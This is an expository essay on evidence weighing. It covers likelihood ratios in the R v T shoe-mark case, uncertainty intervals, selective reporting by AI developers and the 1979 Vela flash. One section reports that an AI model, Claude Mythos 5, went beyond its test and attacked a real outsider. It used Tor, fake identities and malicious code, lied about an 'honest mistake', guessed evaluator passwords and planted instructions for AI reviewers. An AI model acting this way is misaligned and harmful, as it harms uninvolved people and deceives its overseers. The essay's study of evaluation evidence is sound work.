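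### Four ratios for a shoe mark

Police found a pair of size 11 Nike trainers at the home of the defendant, whom the court called T. Mr. Ryder, an examiner at the Forensic Science Service, compared them with marks at the murder scene. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains that he assumed T's trainers would certainly match if they had made the marks. Each likelihood ratio was therefore 1 divided by the share of other shoes that would also match.

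| Feature | Share of other shoes that would match | Basis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 20% | Shoes his laboratory had examined | 5 |
| Size | 10% | A trade figure of 3%, raised because a mark shows size only roughly | 10 |
| Wear | 50% | His own estimate | 2 |
| Damage | Almost 100% | His own estimate | 1 |
| Together | 1% | | 100 |

The multiplication was more careful than the one in the Clark trial. StatsChat's *The use of Bayes’ Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom?* (2011), by the forensic statistician James Curran, notes that Ryder seems to have estimated wear among shoes that already had the right pattern and size, which accounts for dependence between the features.

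Ryder's reports contained none of these numbers. He wrote only that there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks, his laboratory's phrase for ratios between 10 and 100. According to The Forensic Institute's *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011), a defense adviser found the formula in Ryder's working papers after the trial.

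The jury heard different figures from Ryder under cross-examination. He said that Nike had distributed 786,000 pairs with this sole over about ten years, 3% of them in size 11, and that Britons had bought nearly 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven or eight years. Those figures give ratios of about 380 for the pattern and 33 for the size, or roughly 12,700 combined, before considering wear. The figures he gave in court were much less favorable to T than the calculation he left out of his reports.

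### What the court objected to

The court said that using likelihood ratios to form an opinion without disclosing them at trial was "contrary to principles of open justice". That objection is hard to answer because, if the jury had seen the table, T's lawyers could have asked why half of all similar shoes would show the same wear, and why Ryder described the pattern as so much rarer in his testimony than in his notes.

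The judges also thought the data too poor for any formula. The laboratory's database held 8,122 shoes, whereas Britons buy some 42 million pairs a year. Nobody had figures for counterfeits, and a local discount could make one shoe common in one area. The court ruled that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios to form their opinions, at least until better data existed. Examiners could say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and sometimes go further from experience, but they should not call such an opinion scientific.

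Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a statement responding to the judgment. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), which expands on that statement, warns that people could read the judgment as opposing the logical interpretation of evidence. Redmayne and colleagues point out that "could have made" the mark is true of every other matching shoe, yet jurors may take it to mean "probably made". They add that an expert who relies on experience is also relying on data, but the data is held in memory, where nobody can check it.

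They also think the court was wrong to worry about the size of the database. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can represent tens of millions of voters. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part III)* (2012) makes the same point with a stadium full of marbles. Tripling the number of marbles hardly affects the sample size needed to estimate the share that are blue. If the 8,122 shoes were a random sample, the true share with T's pattern would very probably lie between 19% and 21%, and the ratio for the pattern between 4.8 and 5.2.

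Deciding which shoes to count is a more serious problem. The database covered shoes from people suspected of crimes, which may represent the shoes of other possible culprits better than national sales figures do. Using the sales figures instead changes the likelihood ratio for the pattern from 5 to 380. The court was right that the data could produce very different results, but a larger sample from the same laboratory would not have resolved that difference.

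*Bayesianism Not Banned in Britain* (2011) defends the ruling. It quotes the laboratory's principal scientist, who accepted that examiners left numbers out of reports because of doubts about the data. It concludes that the examiners first reached their opinions by trained judgment and then chose numbers to fit. If so, the numbers would have made the opinions look better supported than they were.

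Courts later gave experts more freedom to offer opinions without statistics. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) describes a 2011 appeal in which the court allowed a shoe-mark examiner to express a degree of support, provided he did not call it scientific. In R v Dlugosz (2013), a DNA case, the Court of Appeal cited R v T when it rejected the argument that an expert's evaluation must always be based on statistics.

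### One number or an interval?

Forensic statisticians who agreed that R v T was wrong still disagreed about how to report an uncertain ratio. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* that an expert should give a single number. The share of people with a certain DNA profile is a real quantity, so an expert can describe uncertainty about it with a probability distribution. They say a likelihood ratio expresses the expert's state of knowledge rather than a real quantity, and the expert has already allowed for uncertainty about the share by averaging over the distribution.

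They support this with a bet. A person chooses between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize in a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the person has no preference is their probability of rain, and there can be only one such number. They also object that nobody can multiply prior odds by an interval, and that reporting only its lower end would mean choosing an unlikely value without a good reason.

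Other statisticians want to report the ratio's uncertainty as well. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) accepts likelihood ratios as the best framework but disagrees with Taroni and colleagues that one value is enough. Taylor and Balding report in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?* that courts increasingly ask for error rates or intervals, but they argue against attaching these to a ratio.

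A hypothetical AI case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a detector flags 90% of transcripts in which a model lied and none of 300 control transcripts in which it was honest. It then flags the disputed transcript. Dividing 0.9 by zero gives an infinite ratio, which would prove the lie whatever the prior. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 500 would produce no false alarms in 300 controls more than half the time.

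To get a single number, an analyst can start with a uniform prior, which treats every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s false alarms in n controls, the average rate is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

which in this case is 1/302. The ratio is 0.9 × 302, or about 270. (The DNA formula that Taroni and colleagues give also counts the suspect's own profile as a match, which has no counterpart here.)

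An analyst who prefers an interval would look for the highest false-alarm rate q that is still reasonably compatible with the controls. The usual 95% upper bound solves

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a q of about 1% and a ratio of about 90.

With prior odds of 1 to 9, the ratio of 270 gives a 97% probability that the model lied, and the ratio of 90 gives 91%. A 0.95 standard requires a ratio of 171, so whether the evidence meets it would depend on how the ratio is reported.

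For one flag, the averaging is correct if the adjudicator accepts the prior. Using 90 instead would add caution that belongs in the standard of proof. But the prior is a choice, and the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives a ratio of about 540. An analyst who expected a false-alarm rate of 15%, and held that view as firmly as if 3 of 20 earlier controls had been flagged, would get 96. A reader who sees only "270" can't tell that the same controls give such different ratios under other priors.

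The average also isn't enough when the detector is used twice. Suppose it flags two transcripts, and the model either lied in both or was honest in both. Averaging over the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate gives a joint ratio of about 37,000, compared with roughly 74,000 from squaring 270, because if the rate is higher than expected, it is higher for both transcripts. The second flag therefore multiplies the ratio by about half as much as the first, even if the detector's errors are otherwise independent.

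A likelihood ratio alone also doesn't show how easily new tests could change it. A detector with 1,000 false alarms in 300,000 controls has the same ratio of 270 as the first detector, which had one in 300. Three false alarms in the next 300 controls would cut the first detector's ratio to about 135 but barely change the second's. An adjudicator deciding whether to order more tests needs the counts as well as the ratio.

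### Whose likelihood ratio?

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), question whether an expert should provide a likelihood ratio at all. They point out that Bayes' rule describes how one person updates their own beliefs, so a decision-maker should multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. The theory doesn't justify substituting the expert's ratio, because that ratio depends on the expert's personal choices.

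On this view, the expert's statement is new evidence, and the decision-maker should ask how probable it was under each hypothesis. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) gives the example of an expert who reports that glass fragments came from a particular window. Suppose the listener knows only that the expert is more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false. If the listener treats every pair of probabilities that fits this description as equally plausible, the probability of the expert saying this averages 2/3 when it is true and 1/3 when it is false. The report then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, however confident the expert sounds.

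Test results can make the expert's report stronger evidence. If the expert reported a match in 95% of tests with a true match and 5% of tests without one, the listener's likelihood ratio would be about 10 after 20 tests of each kind and about 16 after 100 of each, approaching 19 as the tests accumulated.

In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call this a straw man. They agree that decision-makers must form their own ratios and say that, as far as they know, nobody has ever suggested otherwise. Lund and Iyer later gave counterexamples, including a 1992 passage in which Robertson and Vignaux advise an expert to say "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson also co-authored the 2018 response. The two sides differ less in practice than their tone suggests, since both want experts to explain their methods and disclose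 how well those methods have performed.

They differ more over how to choose a statistical model. Lund and Iyer argue that when several models fit the data, no expertise can justify picking just one. They propose setting criteria for a reasonable model, showing the range of likelihood ratios such models produce, and repeating this with stricter and looser criteria. They call the ordered sets of assumptions a lattice and the resulting ranges an uncertainty pyramid.

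A rough version for R v T might vary the share of size 11 shoes between 3% and 10%, and the ratio for wear between 1 and 2. With only the laboratory's pattern data, the combined ratio runs from 50 to about 330. Adding national sales data raises the upper end to about 25,000. The jury would have seen that the choice of database mattered far more than the estimate of wear.

Gittelson and colleagues accept that this kind of sensitivity analysis is good practice, but object that trying different models on one set of data often covers only a small part of the possible variation. The range also has no natural limits, and each party could propose assumptions that favor its case, as with reference classes. The adjudicator would have to decide in advance which assumptions are reasonable, and would still need its own ratio to reach a finding.

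Lund and Iyer's approach also depends on tests in which the truth is known, and these are scarce for a charge such as knowing deception. *In Defence of Subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, argues that a probability represents a state of knowledge and so can be assigned without frequency data. That is true, but a developer facing a penalty could fairly ask why the regulator's state of knowledge should count against it when no test supports the probability the regulator assigned.

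### The ceiling set by gross error

Neither 270 nor 90 allows for gross errors, such as a mislabeled transcript or the wrong version of the model. As in the Adams case, their probability adds to that of an ordinary false alarm:

likelihood ratio ≈ h ÷ (q + g)

where h is the hit rate, q is the detector's own false-alarm rate and g is the probability that a gross error produces a flag in an innocent case. If g is 1 in 1,000, the ratio can never exceed 1,000, even for a perfect detector. With a 90% hit rate, the ceiling is 900.

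For the detector with 300 clean controls, adding this g lowers the ratio from 270 to about 210. Adding more controls would soon stop raising the ratio much. With 100,000 clean controls, the ratio would be about 90,000 if nobody made mistakes, but only 890 with a g of 1 in 1,000.

If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test of 300 controls has about a 74% chance of missing it, even if staff handle the controls exactly like real cases.

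Using several detectors doesn't raise the ceiling if they all read the same transcript. Three independent detectors with ratios of 100 each would have a joint ratio of a million, but the possibility that the transcript belongs to another model still caps it at 1,000. It would be more useful to have a second team retrieve the transcript from the original logs and confirm the model version. If this reduced g to 1 in 100,000, the ceiling would rise a hundredfold. An expert who reports a ratio in the millions implies that the chance of such a mistake is below one in a million, and should have to show why.

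### What an interval captures

The 95% bound on the detector's false-alarm rate accounts for sampling error, which is the possibility that the 300 controls produced, by chance, a lower false-alarm rate than a much larger set of similar transcripts would. Testing more controls reduces this error.

The bound doesn't cover the choice of model. Suppose a transcript scores four standard deviations above the average for honest transcripts, higher than any control, and half of all lies score at least that high. If honest scores follow a bell curve, about 1 in 32,000 would reach that level, so the likelihood ratio for a score at least that high is about 16,000. If they follow a curve with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with ten degrees of freedom), about 1 in 1,700 would, and the ratio is about 840. Three hundred controls may not be enough to tell the curves apart. An analyst who assumes a bell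 curve can therefore calculate a narrow interval around 16,000 even though the ratio may be about 840.

The bound also does not cover a shift between test and field conditions. If the controls were short conversations and the disputed transcript is a hacking exercise lasting many hours, the false-alarm rate might be 5% instead of 1% or less. The ratio would then be 18. Testing thousands more short conversations would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate, just as examining more suspects' shoes could not have shown how common T's trainers were in the general population. Lund and Iyer acknowledge that most validation tests differ from the case at hand. They regard the relevance of those tests as a personal judgment, so they want decision-makers to see the data.

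An adjudicator could ask for the results under each assumption. This table shows them for the detector with 300 clean controls, using prior odds of 1 to 9.

| Assumption | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls show the exact rate | 0 | Infinite | 100% |
| Average, uniform prior | 0.33% | 270 | 97% |
| The same, plus gross errors in 1 in 1,000 cases | 0.43% | 210 | 96% |
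| 95% upper bound | 1% | 90 | 91% |
| Higher rate in the field | 5% | 18 | 67% |

The adjudicator can also work backward from the standard of proof, as with the break-even prior. Dividing the hit rate of 0.9 by the required ratio of 171 gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 0.53%. A detector with that rate would get through 300 controls without a false alarm about one time in five, so the tests don't rule it out. About 570 controls without a false alarm would bring the 95% upper bound down to 0.53%, but that bound would apply only to transcripts like the ones tested.

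## Two investigations of one incident: evidence produced by the party under investigation

The detector's 300 clean controls would be much weaker evidence if the accused developer had picked them. Developers supply most of the evidence about their own models, and others can seldom compare it with anything. On October 23, 2026, however, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each published an investigation of the same attack. Claude Mythos 5 had carried out the attack in July, during the test in which it acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs.

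### An attack on a stranger's code

AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network used software from GitHub and searched there for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

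Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account through the anonymity network Tor and submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) containing malicious code. It used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change. AISI's security staff noticed the Tor traffic on July 28, and AISI found no resulting harm.

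AISI also had to explain its own conduct. It had no monitoring designed for real-time use during the test, and some of its prompts wrongly prohibited the intended solution. It could have played down these failures by blaming the model, just as Anthropic could have blamed the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely.

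### Two analyses of the same transcripts

A few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts, and the two groups discussed their findings as they worked. AISI's team, Järviniemi and colleagues, had the full written reasoning of every model they tested but lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.

Their main experiment used the summary that a model writes of its earlier work when a transcript grows too long. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was real and the internet was live. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the attack. Once they had inserted about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still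 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The original summary had called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, so the model had less reason than in July to believe it was in a simulation. That makes its persistence better evidence of recklessness, but weaker evidence of what it believed during the incident. The results also depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models often attacked after saying that this would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

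The team listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers often use such assistants, so the file has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Mythos 5 still cited it in 90% of its answers. The team saw no invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real.

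XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic also examined the other eight runs. In six, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better.

Agreement between the two investigations is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones would be. AISI ran its simulations with a version of Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to run the scenarios and classify the results. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 was biased toward Anthropic, but any mistake it tends to make could have affected AISI's results throughout. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends using several different language models for important reviews,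 partly because a single model may miss something.

### Why newer models behaved better

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

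A rough calculation suggests that test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in almost every run. If training changed nothing, the model would still attack in 60% of the runs in which it suspected no test. Assuming that suspicion always stopped it, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of all runs to attack in only 0.3% of them. Allowing for chance in a sample of 300 runs lowers the 99.5% to about 97%. Such high awareness is conceivable, since Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in 96% of runs in a different AISI evaluation. But if Mythos 5.1 suspected no test in as few as a tenth of its runs, something else must also have reduced the attacks.

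Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation, while AISI has little to lose by leaving the question open. This is a reason to ask Anthropic for more evidence, such as attack rates in runs where neither the trace nor the internal readings indicate suspicion.

### What a reported result is worth

When a developer publishes a clean result, the adjudicator learns that the developer chose to report it. The likelihood ratio is therefore

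P(party reports this result | breach) ÷ P(party reports this result | no breach)

If the developer ran one analysis and would have published it either way, the likelihood ratio for the published report equals the ratio for the result itself. Suppose the analysis had a 0.3 probability of coming out clean if there was a breach and 0.9 if there was not. A clean result then favors no breach by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3.

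Now suppose the developer ran five independent analyses and reported only one, which was clean. If there was a breach, the probability of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If there was no breach, it is 1 − 0.1⁵, or almost 1. The factor falls to 1.2. If the odds were even beforehand, the report lowers the probability of a breach to 45%, whereas a clean result from a single analysis would have lowered it to 25%.

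| Analyses run | Chance of a clean one if breach | Chance of a clean one if no breach | Factor favoring innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 83% | Almost 100% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | Almost 100% | 1.03 |

The hidden results could matter far more than the published one. An incriminating result favors a breach by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7. Suppose the developer ran five analyses and published one clean result. If the other four were incriminating, the five together would favor a breach by 7⁴ ÷ 3, or about 800. If all five were clean, they would favor innocence by 243. An adjudicator who doesn't know how many analyses the developer ran has to average over the possibilities. If one and five are equally likely, the published result favors innocence by about 1.7.

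Selection distorts the evidence less when the analyses depend on one another. Five near-copies of one test would all produce the same result, so the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them and the factor would stay at 3. Selection distorts the evidence most when a developer tries several different methods, as a thorough investigation should.

Selection can also happen inside a single analysis. Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had first called this likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Even without pressure, asking only those five to reconsider could lower the number of employees who held that view but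 could not raise it.

The developer usually also supplies the 0.3 in the example, which is the chance that a guilty model passes. Redwood Research discusses Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview, an earlier model, if that model had been coherently misaligned. If the chance of passing were actually 0.6, a clean result would favor innocence by a factor of only 1.5, even if the developer reported it honestly.

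### Admissions against interest

The same reasoning can make a damaging report stronger evidence. If a developer with five results would have published any clean one it had, publishing an incriminating result implies that all five were incriminating. The likelihood ratio is then 7⁵, or nearly 17,000. American courts admit some hearsay on the similar theory that people rarely make statements so contrary to their own interests unless they believe them.

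Real admissions are rarely that strong. Anthropic called Mythos 5's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). But AISI had disclosed the fake identities in August, so Anthropic could not have kept them secret. Its choice of words is better evidence than its account of the facts, because Anthropic could have described the same facts more gently. AISI's acknowledgment that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior deserves some weight for the same reason.

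A statement that damages a developer may also benefit it. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes critics who suspect developers of publicizing rogue AI to advertise their models' power or to win rules that stifle open-source rivals. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that companies are setting their models up to fail. A more ordinary concern is that a developer accused of a knowing violation might admit to a reckless one. The admission would be good evidence of recklessness but would not help establish whether the violation was knowing.

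### When silence is evidence

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a party's silence can reveal that its evidence is unfavorable, if everyone knows that the party holds evidence it can withhold but not falsify. Suppose a developer holds a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It would publish a 5, so observers would take silence to mean 4 or less, and a developer with a 4 would then have a reason to publish too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2, so only a developer with a 1 stays silent.

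The argument is weaker when nobody knows whether the evidence exists. In the earlier example, a developer known to have run one analysis, and certain to publish it if clean, would reveal an incriminating result by its silence, with a ratio of 7. If there was only a 50% chance that it had run the analysis, the ratio would be

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.5

Legitimate secrecy also weakens the inference from silence. If the developer had certainly run the analysis but would withhold 30% of clean results to protect trade secrets, silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1.

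eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a case that resembles silence. Withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI might suggest that Anthropic feared the results. But Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the incidents, and AISI later tested the model anyway. The inference would be stronger if a regulator had ordered a specific test and the developer had refused without giving a reason.

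US federal courts may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. An AI regulator could apply a stricter rule to deleted logs that it had told developers to keep, because otherwise a developer that carelessly lost its logs would be better off than one that kept them.

### Corfu Channel and evidence under another state's control

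In Corfu Channel (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania had known about mines in its waters, when Albania controlled most of the evidence. Two British warships had struck the mines in 1946, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But because that control could prevent Britain from obtaining direct proof, the court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying, so the court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

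The ruling helps the accuser without lowering the standard of proof. If the accuser could not have obtained direct proof whether or not the accusation was true, its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does not weaken the case, unlike the rodeo organizer's missing ticket stub.

A developer controls the activations, training data and model copies that might show what the model represented as real. An adjudicator following Corfu Channel could infer what the model knew from its observable behavior, such as the attacks that continued after 16 corrections, but would still have to meet the usual standard of proof.

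In the same judgment, the court declined to draw an adverse inference from Britain's refusal, on grounds of secrecy, to hand over naval orders. A developer that withholds training details could rely on that part of the ruling, but its argument would be weaker before a regulator that can inspect trade secrets in private.

### Research done for a dispute

US courts consider whether an expert did their research specifically for the lawsuit. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow, two families claimed that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. In 1993, the Supreme Court set a new test for scientific evidence and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. In 1995, the Ninth Circuit called it a "very significant fact" whether experts' testimony grew out of independent research or whether they had developed their opinions in order to testify. It reasoned that the prospect of payment was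 less likely to bias research that predated the lawsuit, and that such research must usually meet scientific standards to attract funding. The families' experts had done no independent research of this kind and had not published their conclusions, and the court excluded their evidence.

Research done for litigation can still qualify if its sponsor offers other objective support, such as peer review. The court also made an exception for fields such as fingerprinting, whose main use is in court.

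For an AI finding, the tools need to be assessed separately from how investigators use them. Petri and natural language autoencoders existed before the July incident, so nobody designed them to excuse or condemn Mythos 5. But researchers chose the questions, edits and scoring rules for this incident after they knew what had happened. AISI compiled its list of invalid reasons from answers it had already seen, which is sensible in exploratory work but leaves room for the same kind of bias.

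### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews in 2026 show how much the terms of access can vary, even between one evaluator and one company.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's research abilities in September under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* five days later, but they had worked under earlier terms and used only Anthropic's internal report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal data.

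| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor point |
| September: Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's data, plus a few METR tests | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| October: high-stakes misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor wording changes |
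| November: speed of AI research | Extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Whether a veto is worse than a redaction depends on what the public knows. In March, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published. A secret review subject to a veto would be like the hidden analyses in the calculation.

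In November, METR could criticize Anthropic and disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but says it is plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Deeper access made METR better informed but left readers less able to check its reasoning. Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other AI developers, which may well be true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. For a compliance finding, an adjudicator could read the redacted evidence in private and state how much the likelihood ratio depends on it.

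### Remedies

An analysis plan fixed in advance prevents a developer from choosing its best result afterward. If the plan names one analysis, a clean result again favors innocence by a factor of 3. Medical researchers have done this for years. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large US-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers began registering their main outcomes in advance. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. Writing a plan in advance is harder for AI incidents, because investigators often don't know what to test until they have read the transcripts. They could explore half of the transcripts, write a plan and then apply it to the other half.

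Investigators who must log every analysis can still explore freely. If the log contains five results, the adjudicator can multiply all five likelihood ratios, adjusting for dependence, instead of guessing how many results the developer hid. The developer might omit runs, so an auditor would need to compare the log with computing records. It would also help if someone independent of the developer chose the transcripts. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the company's own incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which limits Anthropic's ability to choose the evidence. But the agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it.

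A rerun by a neutral body can catch selective use of evidence and mistakes, but it costs more and requires access to the model. The body also needs its own tools, or at least a way to check any it borrows. AISI could test whether relying on Opus 5 to judge transcripts affected its results by having people or another company's model reclassify a sample of them.

Blind tests address the other weakness, the values 0.3 and 0.9. A neutral body could run the developer's method on a mix of transcripts from known breaches and innocent ones, and measure how often it calls each kind clean. METR also recommends reserving some alignment tests that developers never use to improve their models. Otherwise, as Cotra warns, training may only have taught a model to do well on the tests.

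If a regulator could require only one of these, the log would be the best choice. It takes few resources to keep, works after an unexpected incident, and makes omissions easier to detect. It can't show that a method works, so a case that depends on a new method would also need a blind test.

### The case against heavy discounts

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. In March, METR raised concerns about Anthropic's scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking. Anthropic privately explained that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had checked those by hand, which helped persuade METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor. AISI said it lacked the training information needed to explain Mythos 5's behavior with high confidence. An adjudicator who ignored the developer's evidence would often miss the best available.

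Heavily discounting clean results could also discourage developers from investigating. If an adjudicator treated every clean result as worthless but gave full weight to every incriminating one, an analysis could only hurt the developer that ran it. The developer would be safest running none, and the adjudicator could not use Milgrom's argument to penalize its silence because there would be no hidden result. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of its own incidents after running further experiments. A company with an incentive to avoid investigating might never have run them.

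The discount should therefore depend on what the developer leaves undisclosed. A clean result should count for its full factor of 3 if the log is complete, but closer to 1.2 if there is no record of other attempts. If regulators want to reward candor further, they can reduce the penalty for breaches that developers report themselves, which would encourage disclosure without misstating the strength of the evidence.

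## The 1979 Vela flash: a treaty question decided without numbers

Disputes over evidence can last for decades even when none of it came from the accused. On September 22, 1979, Vela 6911, a US satellite built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light. The flash came from a region 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa, parts of two oceans and a piece of Antarctica. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the two main suspects, South Africa and Israel, had both joined it. No government has admitted to a test, and American scientists never agreed on what caused the flash.

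A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice because its fireball is transparent at first, then opaque, then transparent again. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first. Wright and De Geer write in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that natural sources might imitate the brightness or the timing but not both. The record of the Vela flash fitted a small bomb of one or two kilotons.

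### What the panels concluded

The CIA consulted three outside scientists in the following weeks. *Memorandum for the Files* (1979) records their view that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion, although the satellite's two light sensors agreed less than usual. One of the three, the physicist Richard Garwin, recalls in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019) that he would have bet two to one on a test.

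Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina of MIT. Under their instructions, *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, they were to try to set "quantitative limits" on the probability of a natural cause. In May 1980 the panel replied that it could not compute the likelihood of a nuclear explosion, but its collective judgment was that the signal probably did not come from one. Press (1980) gave three reasons in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*: there was no persuasive corroborating evidence of a test, some earlier non-nuclear signals had looked partly nuclear, and this signal had discrepancies that signals from earlier explosions lacked.

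One panel member told a journalist that the panel first put the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of a test and ended at 4 to 1 against. That shift implies a combined likelihood ratio of 1/16, but the panel never said how much each piece of evidence contributed.

Scientists at the weapons laboratories and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) mostly disagreed with the panel. Martin (1980), in *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, reports that Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a whitewash and said the weight of the evidence pointed to a nuclear event, but he didn't say how he had weighed it either.

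### The satellite's record

Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, and later evidence confirmed that every one was a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). This record falls short of proving that the 1979 flash was also nuclear. France and China, which had not joined the treaty, carried out many atmospheric tests in those years, so most double flashes would have been genuine even if the satellites sometimes erred.

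Suppose the satellites produced one false double flash for every 100 real ones. The first 41 would then have a two-in-three chance of all being real. If real tests then became 100 times rarer, because only secret ones remained, half of all double flashes would be false. The satellites' record is therefore less reason to trust a surprising flash over an empty ocean than an expected one over a French test site.

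Press pointed out that if the satellite had failed, it had "failed safe" by giving a false alarm instead of missing an explosion. He wanted detection thresholds kept low enough to produce occasional false alarms. Such a system needs other evidence to confirm its alarms.

### The mismatch between the light sensors

The two sensors differed in sensitivity, but their readings should have kept the same relationship in every explosion. During the first pulse, that relationship matched the one in 12 earlier explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded, but during the second it did not. A small object near the satellite could affect each sensor differently and so change the relationship, whereas a distant explosion should not. The panel therefore treated the mismatch as its main reason to doubt that the flash was a nuclear test.

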